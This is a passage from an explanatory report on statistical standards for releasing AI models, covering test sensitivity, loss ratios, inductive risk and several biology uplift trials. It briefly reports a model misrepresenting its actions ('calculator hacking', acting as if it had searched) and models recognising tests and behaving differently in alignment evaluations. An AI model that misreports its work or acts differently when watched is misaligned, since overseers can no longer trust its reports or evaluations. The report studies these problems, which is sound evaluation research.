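A test may also find no failures because the testers didn't try hard enough or missed harmful replies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". A larger sample doesn't correct for a weak method. If a test catches only one in ten of the failures that a skilled attacker would cause, 520 prompts with no observed failures put the upper bound on the attacker's success rate at about 5.7 percent, rather than 0.57 percent.

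To find out how much a test misses, a developer needs a *positive control*, a model already known to have the dangerous capability. The developer runs the same test on it. If the test doesn't find the capability there, then not finding it in the new model is very little evidence that the new model lacks it. Researchers can make a control by training a model to hide an ability it has, and then check whether the test reveals that ability.

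The control also needs enough trials. If the test finds the capability in ten out of ten independent attempts, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the test finds it at least 74 percent of the time. This is the same zero-failure calculation, with a miss counted as a failure.

A test that often succeeds against dangerous models may still be uninformative, because it might succeed just as often against acceptable ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures for a *campaign*, in which an expert spends a long session trying to break a model. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A developer would need about 4,400 clean prompts to get equally strong evidence that a model's rate of harm is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent. But if the campaign also succeeds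 against 85 percent of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.67, and even five failed campaigns are slightly weaker evidence than one in the first example.

This is a good argument for spending money on skilled attackers instead of longer lists of prompts. But an expert's whole campaign counts as one trial, no matter how many prompts it includes, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones. A developer that counted 100 prompts from one campaign as 100 trials would greatly exaggerate its evidence.

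Williams and colleagues show how a developer can allow for imperfect detection. After GPT-5.4's release, they searched about 700,000 sampled replies for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of such behaviour at about 0.0004 percent. But they assumed that their search would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten different new behaviours. They therefore set their threshold in advance at about 0.003 percent, nearly seven times higher.

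They also had a rough positive control. GPT-5.1 had developed a habit they call "calculator hacking", in which it used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Their automated search of simulated conversations would have caught this before release. They call this limited evidence because it involved a single, fairly common behaviour. It doesn't show that the search would find something rarer or better hidden.

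### Models that recognise tests

Positive controls can fail if the new model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. It classified at least 98.9 percent of the records from every kind of traditional test as tests, and misclassified 5.4 percent of the records from real use as tests. The tests were often recognisable from their format, such as a prompt that looked like an exam question.

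A model can recognise a test without behaving better because of it, and many of these tests measured ordinary skills such as coding and mathematics. But in tests of alignment, the model mentioned that it was being evaluated in between 1.2 and 26.8 percent of its written reasoning, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. Williams and colleagues also found that such reasoning was more likely to affect the model's decisions in those tests than in simulated conversations.

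If a model gives harmful replies only when it thinks nobody is testing it, 300,000 recognisable test prompts could produce no harmful replies. The upper bound on the rate of harmful replies would then be 0.001 percent in tests, but the developer would have learned almost nothing about the rate in use. Using a control model that doesn't recognise tests would add false confidence, because the developer would wrongly assume that a test that works on the control also works on the new model. Replaying real conversations is a better check. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1 percent of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones.

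## Setting the standard from the costs of the two errors

However thoroughly a developer tests a model, some probability remains that it is too dangerous to release. Under the balance of probability, the developer can release the model if that probability is no more than 50 percent, because false reassurance and a false alarm count as equally bad. If one is worse, the developer can work out a different limit from the *loss ratio*, L, which is the loss from releasing a dangerous model divided by the loss from needlessly holding back a safe one.

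1. Let p be the probability that the model is too dangerous, and count the cost of a false alarm as 1. False reassurance then costs L.
2. If the developer releases the model, the expected cost (the cost of the mistake times its probability) is p × L.
3. If the developer holds the model back, the expected cost is 1 − p.
4. Release costs no more than holding back when p × L ≤ 1 − p, which rearranges to p ≤ 1/(1 + L).

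If false reassurance is exactly as bad as a false alarm, the loss ratio is 1 and the standard is the balance of probability. A developer that wants to be 95 percent sure of safety is treating false reassurance as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If false reassurance is 100 times as bad, the developer can accept only about a 1 percent probability of danger.

In the invented trial, 10 of 50 people succeeded without the model. With flat priors, the limits work out as follows:

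| Loss ratio | Highest acceptable probability of danger | Most successes with the model that still allow release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 17 |
| 3 | 25% | 14 |
| 10 | 9% | 12 |
| 19 | 5% | 10 |
| 100 | 1% | 8 |

Fifteen people succeeded with the model, which put the probability of a rise above the 15-point margin at about 26 percent. The developer should therefore release the model only if false reassurance is less than about 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If false reassurance were 100 times as bad, the model would pass only if people did worse with it than without it, so even a harmless model would fail more often than it passed.

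Running the calculation backwards shows the loss ratio that a fixed standard implies. A developer using the ordinary significance test would release the model after 17 successes, when the probability of danger is about 43 percent. That makes sense only if false reassurance is at most 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. With 25 people in each group and five successes without the model, a developer using the same test would release the model after ten successes with it, when the probability of danger is 61 percent. That developer would be treating a false alarm as the worse mistake, probably without realising it.

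Kaur turns the rule into a target for testing. The posterior odds of danger must be at most 1/L, so the likelihood ratio from the test must be at most 1/(L × prior odds). With a loss ratio L of 100 and even prior odds, the result must be at least 100 times as probable from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one. If a dangerous model gives harmful replies to 1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5 percent, the tester needs 915 prompts without a harmful reply. With prior odds of danger of 1 to 9, the tester would need only 478.

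### Thresholds for new drugs

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) chose significance levels for drug trials based on the costs of the two errors. Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects without benefit, and regulators usually limit the chance of this to 2.5 percent. Rejecting an effective drug leaves patients untreated. Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated both costs from data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States, then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected cost.

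For pancreatic cancer, the best significance level was 27.9 percent. Only about 1 percent of patients with the most advanced stage survive five years, so they lose little by trying a drug that doesn't work. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best level was 1.2 percent, stricter than the usual standard. For cirrhosis of the liver, it was 16.6 percent.

American regulators have started to allow this kind of reasoning. In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on trials that use prior and posterior probabilities. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a company can set its criterion for success by limiting false positives, by requiring a certain posterior probability, or by weighing benefits against risks. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*,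 stresses that the company must justify the criterion it chooses.

AI developers can copy the method more easily than they can get the numbers it needs. Cancer registries record how many people die of each disease, but nobody has comparable records of the damage people do with dangerous AI models.

### Can scientists leave the costs to someone else?

Weighing lives against delays is a moral judgement, and many scientists would rather leave it to others. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that they can't:

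1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make moral judgements as part of their work.

Rudner argued, for example, that we should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now call this the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

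Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgement, but denied that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor wants to give to children and a vet wants to give to pet monkeys. The batch might be safe enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single decision to accept it as safe would suit both. If the laboratory applied the stricter standard to both, the monkeys would needlessly go without the vaccine. Jeffrey thought the laboratory should report the probability that the batch is free of live virus and let the doctor and the vet each decide whether to use it.

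Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 26 percent has to accept the hypothesis that it is 26 percent, which again means deciding that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he called this one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account doesn't resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

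Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that value judgements enter long before anyone calculates a probability. Her main example is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical looked for tumours in the livers of exposed rats and published their diagnoses in 1978. A pathologist examined the same liver slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings gave different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists couldn't agree and settled the diagnoses by majority vote. After their reading lowered the estimated risk, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

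A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will miss some cancers, while calling them all malignant will raise false alarms. Not telling the pathologists which rats had received dioxin would normally keep either kind of error from biasing the comparison. But most of the doubtful growths were in the rats with higher doses, and the pathologists could recognise those rats from other liver damage, so they knew which way their errors would push the result. A regulator who sees only the final count can't undo the pathologists' choices.

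Jeffrey is right that one evaluation can serve decisions in which mistakes have very different consequences. The same test results might justify offering a model through a website but not publishing it for anyone to download. Evaluators should therefore report a probability as well as a verdict. But Douglas shows that the probability already depends partly on the evaluators' judgements about which mistakes to avoid. Graders of an uplift trial have to decide whether a partly correct answer counts as a success, and the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 disagreed about as much as the pathologists did. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

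### When the evaluator sells the model

Jeffrey's division of labour needs two parties, one to estimate the probability and another to decide. An AI developer often does both and also earns money from the release.

Even an honest company may use a loss ratio that is too low, because others bear most of the cost of false reassurance. Suppose a false alarm would cost the company $100 million in lost sales and its customers another $100 million in lost benefits. Releasing a dangerous model would cause $20 billion of damage, and the company would pay $500 million of it. If the company counts only its own costs, its loss ratio is 5 and it would accept up to a 17 percent probability of danger. If it counts everyone's costs, the loss ratio is 100 and the limit is about 1 percent.

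The company may also underestimate the probability. At a loss ratio of 100, lowering an estimate from 2 percent to 1 percent is nearly enough to turn a refusal into a release. A few generous decisions about doubtful answers could lower the estimate that much without anyone intending to cheat, and publishing the loss ratio wouldn't reveal it. Kaur recommends independent evaluation because better statistical methods don't remove a conflict of interest.

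A regulator, rather than the developer, could also set the limit. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that in American aviation the regulator decides what rate of catastrophic accidents is acceptable, whereas AI developers apply their own criteria inconsistently and often leave no safety margin for errors in the assessment. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider regulators the most legitimate body to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable. A regulator has its own biases, since the public may blame it more for a disaster than for a useful product that never appears, but it doesn't earn money from selling the model.

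### Uncertain costs and catastrophic losses

Nobody knows the right loss ratio, and assessors disagree about priors too. These disagreements matter less when all the plausible values lead to the same decision. In the invented trial, people who put the loss ratio at 10 and at 1,000 should both hold the model back. Only someone who puts it below 2.8 should release the model, so assessors should focus on whether the ratio is below 2.8.

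The rule also treats a rise of 16 points and a rise of 60 as equally bad. Suppose instead that harm grows in proportion to the rise, and that the developer set the margin at the point where harm starts to outweigh the model's benefits. The decision then depends only on the average estimated rise, which is 9.6 points. That is below the 15-point margin, so the developer should release the model. This approach would be too lenient if large rises do disproportionate harm, as they might when an attacker has to succeed at several steps in a row.

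This method is harder to apply to catastrophes. If someone judges releasing a dangerous model to be a million times worse than withholding a safe one, the highest acceptable probability of danger is about one in a million, and no realistic test could justify release. The same reasoning would stop almost any new technology for which someone can imagine a disaster.

Releasing a dangerous model doesn't make a catastrophe certain, so the damage should be weighted by the probability that the release adds. Suppose an attack would do $1 trillion of damage, and releasing a model above the margin would add one chance in 10,000 that it happens. The expected damage is $100 million. If a false alarm also costs $100 million, the loss ratio is 1. But if the added chance is one in 100, the loss ratio is 100. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the added chance of an attack that has never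 happened, so this calculation avoids an impossible standard but gives a very uncertain one.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that estimates of risk should inform release decisions without settling them. They suggest that companies state how much risk they would accept, use that level to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. Other industries do set numerical limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing shouldn't exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can use long experience with aircraft parts to check whether a design meets such a limit, but AI developers have no comparable experience to draw on.

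A more cautious approach, which statisticians call *minimax*, is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey called it a policy of extreme pessimism, because it amounts to assuming that nature is trying to do as much harm as possible. He still thought that maximum caution was sometimes wise, but he had no account of when. Preparing for the worst is more reasonable if the danger comes from people, since attackers do look for the most damaging use of a model.

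### The cost of delay

Holding back a useful product can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model of the harm from delay, which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves published in full as *The Enemy of Good*. They compared selling self-driving cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect.

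In one pair of scenarios, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If they go on sale in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, they save 580,000. The difference averages about 500 lives per week of the 20-year delay. Across 500 scenarios, early release always saves more lives in the long run, and in most it also saves more in the short run.

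The result depends partly on an assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. The model also assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale. Kalra and Groves calculated the harm from holding back a safe product, and their model doesn't show how to tell whether a product is safe. Kalra called that an unanswered question and warned that a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a company working on self-driving vehicles, but says this did not influence the report.

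The study gives AI developers a good reason to include the public's lost benefits in the harm of a false alarm. A model that speeds up medical research could save lives, and its developer should count those lives even though it wouldn't be paid for saving most of them. But holding a model back for two months loses two months of benefits, not 20 years. A faulty car also does its damage one crash at a time, which gives regulators a chance to notice the fault and recall the car, whereas a single attack with an AI model could kill many people at once.

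### Hosted models and released weights

The loss ratio also depends on whether the developer can correct its mistake. A *hosted* model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. If the developer publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards.

Suppose a dangerous model would do harm at a steady rate for three years, with total harm 30 times the loss from a false alarm. If the developer published the weights, it could accept at most a 3 percent probability of danger. If it instead hosted the model and could find and fix the problem within three months, the harm would be one-twelfth as large. The loss ratio would fall to 2.5 and the limit would rise to 29 percent. At the invented trial's 26 percent, the developer could offer the model as a hosted service but shouldn't publish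 the weights.

This argument for hosting assumes that harm builds up gradually and that the developer notices it. An attacker might need the model for only a week, and withdrawing it wouldn't erase what they had learned. The developer also has to be willing to restrict a product that people are paying for. If the developer is mainly worried about one catastrophic attack, nearly all the harm may happen within three months, so hosting should raise the limit much less.

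A 2026 post from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, applies the same distinction to testing. If a later trial shows that a hosted model needs stronger safeguards, the developer can add them, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. This reasoning doesn't apply if nobody can undo the release or if the possible harm in the meantime is too great.

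### When to test further

A developer that holds a model back can still release it later, so it should compare releasing now with waiting for better evidence. If a safe model would be useful for a year, holding it back for eight weeks loses about 15 percent of the benefit that holding it back all year would lose. So if releasing an unsafe model is 19 times as bad as holding back a safe one for a year, it is more than 120 times as bad as holding back a safe one for eight weeks. But the developer has to learn something during those weeks, or it could use the same argument to keep waiting indefinitely.

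Health economists have developed ways to calculate the value of further evidence. Claxton's *The irrelevance of inference* (1999) sets out a decision-making approach to evaluating medical technologies, and the University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* describes how such methods can help funders choose which treatments to study next. Further evidence is valuable only if it might change the decision, and its value depends on how likely that is and how much the better decision would save.

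Suppose the developer in the invented trial has a loss ratio of 100. It would hold the model back now, at a 26 percent probability of danger, but it could run a second trial with 200 people in each group. Given the first trial's results, the combined data would have about a 32 percent chance of bringing the probability of danger below 1 percent and allowing release. The chance that they would clear a model whose true rise exceeds the margin is less than 0.1 percent. After subtracting the expected cost of that mistake, the second trial is worth about 26 percent of the cost of a false alarm, or about $53 million if a false alarm costs $200 million. METR puts the cost of an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people at $1.9 million, so even a much larger trial would cost far less than it is worth.

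A developer with a loss ratio of 1 has less reason to wait for a second trial, because it would otherwise release the model immediately. The trial would still be worth about 14 percent of the cost of a false alarm, because it might show that the model was too dangerous to release. If the model would be useful for a year, the loss from an eight-week delay would be about half of the trial's value. If newer models would replace it within six months, the loss would be greater than the trial's value.

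That is a realistic concern. METR says that companies usually plan to release a model a few days to a few weeks after training ends, and that developers launched four new leading models during its eight-week trial. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run before every release. Montazerhodjat and Lo add that a trial should be larger when its result will affect more people, which favours pooling money for a few large trials over running many small ones. For hosted models, this schedule would let developers correct some mistakes after release, but a developer that plans to publish a model's weights would have to wait for the trial.

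## The 2025 laboratory trial of novices, read under each standard

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public test of whether AI models help beginners do practical biology, an eight-week trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial in enough detail for a reader to apply every standard to the same data.

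### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. A statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before learning which group they were in.

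Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring genetic material. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and participants could try as often as they liked.

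Hong and colleagues registered the design before the trial began, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers did make some late changes. For example, they lowered the threshold for success at producing the virus after the trial had ended, and they replaced the planned test with Fisher's exact test because so few people had succeeded. They settled both changes before learning who had used the models, so they couldn't have chosen either one to get a particular result.

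### The results

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The *risk ratio*, the success rate with models divided by the rate without, was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The one-sided p-value was 0.759.

People with models did better on four of the five separate tasks, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

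| Task | Succeeded with the internet alone | Succeeded with models as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, at 68.8 against 55.3 percent, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates for that task were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, with a p-value of 0.025. That result is weaker than it looks, because Hong and colleagues chose not to correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each involves a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks they treated as secondary outcomes would have required a p-value below 0.0125. Leaving out people who quit can also make the groups less comparable,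 although similar numbers (12 and 13) were excluded from each.

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It uses the evidence from each task to inform the estimates for the others, and accounts for differences in participants' skill. It estimates that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 percent *credible interval*, which has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value if the statistical model and its priors are right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI models help at all, meaning that the ratio is above 1, is 85.5 percent. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 77.8 percent probability that AI models help.

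The figure 2.62 appears twice by coincidence. In the main result, it is the upper confidence limit for completing the whole core sequence, which only nine people did. In the pooled analysis, it is the upper credible limit for a typical single task, based on hundreds of attempts at easier and harder work. Quoting "at most 2.6 times" is therefore ambiguous without saying which limit is meant.

### The same data under each standard

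The table treats the trial as if it were the only evidence about one model a developer wants to release. It uses a twofold margin and the fivefold margin that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example. Assuming the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve, the published interval implies about a 13 percent probability that the ratio for a typical task is above 2.

| Standard | Evidence | Reading | Release? |
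| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 percent bar, null hypothesis of no uplift | Core sequence: p-value of 0.759 | Not significant | Yes |
| More likely than not, any uplift | Typical task: 85.5% probability | Probably some uplift | No |
| More likely than not, at least twofold uplift | Typical task: about 13% probability | Probably less than twofold | Yes |
| 95 percent bar, reversed null hypothesis, twofold margin | Typical task: upper limit of 2.62 | Could still be twofold | No |
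| 95 percent bar, reversed null hypothesis, fivefold margin | Typical task: upper limit of 2.62 | Less than fivefold | Yes |
| Loss ratio of 19, twofold margin | Typical task: about 13% probability, against a limit of 5% | Too likely to be twofold | No |

The trial supports release under three of these rules and counts against it under the other three. The choice of margin matters as much as the choice between 95 percent and "more likely than not". With a twofold margin, release is justified only if false reassurance is less than about seven times as bad as a false alarm.

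A credible limit doesn't guarantee the 5 percent error rate of a reversed significance test. The confidence limit for the core sequence, 2.62, is closer to what that test requires. It gives the same two answers, because it is below 5 but above 2.

The result in the second row depends on which evidence the developer uses. With flat priors and only the nine people who completed the core sequence, the probability of any uplift is about 37 percent, so the developer would conclude that the models probably don't help. The pooled analysis reverses that conclusion. Under a standard based on what is more likely given all the evidence, the developer should use the other tasks too, but the verdict then depends on a statistical model that few readers can check.

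An effect can be probable even when the result is not statistically significant. The p-value for growing cells was 0.059, but with flat priors there is about a 96 percent probability that AI models help people grow cells, and about a 41 percent probability that they raise the success rate by more than 15 percentage points.

The 95 percent interval for the core sequence runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with models to 6.9 points higher. The upper end is within the 15-point margin of the invented trial but would exceed a 5-point margin. If the sequence were dangerous, hardly anyone would call a rise of 6.9 points negligible.

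Active Site concluded that the result "gives us some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means fivefold, but not if it means double. Unlike OpenAI in its 2024 study, Hong and colleagues gave an upper limit on the effect, so readers can check the claim against their own idea of "large".

### Why the trial could miss a doubling

When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8 percent of people would complete the core sequence without models and 40.4 percent would complete it with them. About 75 people in each group would have given them a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference.

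The tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had predicted that 58.5 percent of people working without models would assemble the DNA and 42 percent would produce the virus, but only 18 and 12 percent did. Hardly anyone achieved the main outcome, because it required success at all three core tasks.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the success rate they had seen in the group without models. They measured the effect as an *odds ratio*, which compares the number of successes per failure in the groups with and without models. The trial had about 36 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2, a rise from 6.6 to about 12 percent, so it would have missed a near-doubling of the success rate about two times in three. It had 73 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17 percent.

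With five successes in the internet group, the result would have been significant only if at least 13 people with models had succeeded. But two more successes with models would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.2. The researchers would have needed about 250 people in each group to have 80 percent power to detect a true doubling from 6.6 percent, and about 440 for the 95 percent power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

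The trial is informative despite its low power. Its confidence interval rules out a rise of 21.6 points, the size the researchers designed it to detect.

Counting partial progress is a cheaper way to get more information from the same participants. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into smaller steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the people with models reached the step. For each task, their analysis gives a probability of between 81 and 96 percent that models help people get further. But the 21 steps, like the five tasks in OpenAI's study, are not independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

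### A pooled analysis chosen afterwards

Hong and colleagues decided to run the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had completed the harder tasks, which makes selective reporting possible.

As a precaution, the researchers fitted four versions of the statistical model and chose one by *cross-validation*, which measures how well each version predicts data left out when fitting it. The other three gave broadly similar pooled estimates, though they differed on individual tasks. The researchers also published their code, and they reported the main result first and presented this analysis as an addition to it.

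A more serious doubt is whether the tasks should be pooled. Fewer people completed the core sequence with models than without, yet the pooled estimate for that sequence is a 32 percent improvement because it also draws on tasks where models seemed to help, such as growing cells. Pooling is sensible if a model that helps with one laboratory task usually helps with others, but it is misleading if models are good at explaining routine procedures and bad at the step that stops most people.

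The 85.5 percent is therefore a reasonable estimate for a developer to use, but it is weaker evidence than the same figure from a planned analysis would be. Active Site could settle the question by registering the pooled analysis as the main one in its next trial.

### From help in a laboratory to danger

Even a reliable finding of uplift wouldn't show that a model was dangerous. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far evaluations like this trial are from an estimate of real-world risk. The gap is wide here because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, the virus was harmless, and participants did each task separately. Hong and colleagues warn that the results don't show whether someone could set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process alone.

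The trial may also have missed some danger for other reasons. A real attacker could work for more than 156 hours, ask other people for advice, and use specialised software built on top of a model. Many participants also used the models poorly. Forty percent of those with models never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of unhealthy cells might have helped a model identify the problem. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes in a post for METR that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

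Some readers took the result as evidence that beginners lack *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people gain by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits this explanation. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on inexperience for protection, because they think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the beginners learned to grow human cells without help from AI.

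Novices may also be the wrong people to test. A trained biologist who lacks one piece of knowledge has much less to learn than a beginner and can more easily spot bad advice. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts may use AI to work in neighbouring fields. Past attackers have included trained scientists. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology.

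However, there are far more novices than trained biologists, so a model that made novices capable would add many more potential attackers. A developer needs to know about both groups, but the Active Site trial covers only novices, and using it to draw conclusions about experts would be guesswork. Righetti thinks trials with experts are essential but expects them to be much harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit.

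### How forecasters changed their minds

Before the results were known to them, 30 people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what the trial would find. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median predictions for the core sequence:

| | Internet alone | Internet and models |
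| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, mainly because they greatly overestimated what beginners could do without AI. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence that virologists are generally poor at such predictions, but it shows why a developer shouldn't base its prior on a few experts' impressions.

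The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they learned the results. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not account for the whole change.

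That is a modest but reasonable response to a surprising result. Beginners' laboratory skill is only one of the things that determine whether an outbreak happens, and the trial did not rule out a doubling of that skill.

Parry and colleagues then asked about an imaginary repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and 5 percent without. The median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose to 0.7 percent. This gives a rough estimate of the loss ratio. An extra 0.4 percentage points of risk, multiplied by the minimum damage of $1 trillion, is an expected loss of $4 billion. If a false alarm costs $200 million, as in the earlier example, the loss ratio is 20, and a developer could accept at most about a 5 percent probability that its model gives fivefold uplift. The calculation assumes that one release causes the whole increase, which would overstate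 the loss if similar models were already available. It also counts only one year of risk and the minimum damage, which understates the loss.

### Much larger effects on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when beginners worked at a computer. Their 57 participants answered difficult biology questions and did longer design and programming tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. The control group had only the internet, and the others could also use several models from about the same period as those in the Active Site trial.

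People with models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. These figures are odds ratios. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. People with models also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets of questions for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores.

This result is clearly significant under the ordinary 95 percent standard. If accuracy started at 5 percent, the interval would put the increased accuracy between about 12 and 27 percent. The study therefore shows more than a twofold increase but can't rule out a fivefold one. A developer with a twofold margin would have failed to show safety in the laboratory trial, whereas this study would show that the uplift exceeded the margin.

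The design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten participants worked both with and without models, but in a fixed order instead of a random one, and the other 47 typically did one task each. On one long virology task, people with models did no better than those without, scoring 53 percent against 58. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, which probably left less for the models to add. But these weaknesses are unlikely to explain such a large overall effect.

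Models working alone often outscored the beginners who used them, so the way people used the models partly limited uplift. Uplift could therefore grow as people learned to use the models better, even if the models stayed the same.

The two studies can both be right, because answering a question about an experiment is different from carrying it out. A developer that tested only computer-based tasks would overestimate how much its model helps beginners in a laboratory. But the computer-based result may be more relevant for an attacker who already has laboratory skills.

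### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* shows how little a very small trial can settle. Ten staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none with experience of this kind of work, spent three days trying to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model.

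On the first attempt, one person succeeded without the model and three with it. After those who had failed tried again, the totals were three without the model and four with it. Chemical tests then confirmed the protein for two people without the model and three with it. The staff helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

The first-attempt result has a one-sided p-value of about 0.26, far from significant. With flat priors, it gives about an 88 percent probability that the model helps, slightly higher than the 85.5 percent from Active Site's pooled analysis of 153 people. The confirmed results give about 72 percent. One person's outcome can change these figures substantially, so a developer that looked only at the probability would give the ten-person pilot far too much weight.

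### Newer models

The Active Site trial tested models from mid-2025, and two newer ones became available to participants only in the trial's last few weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published the results, companies had released more capable models.

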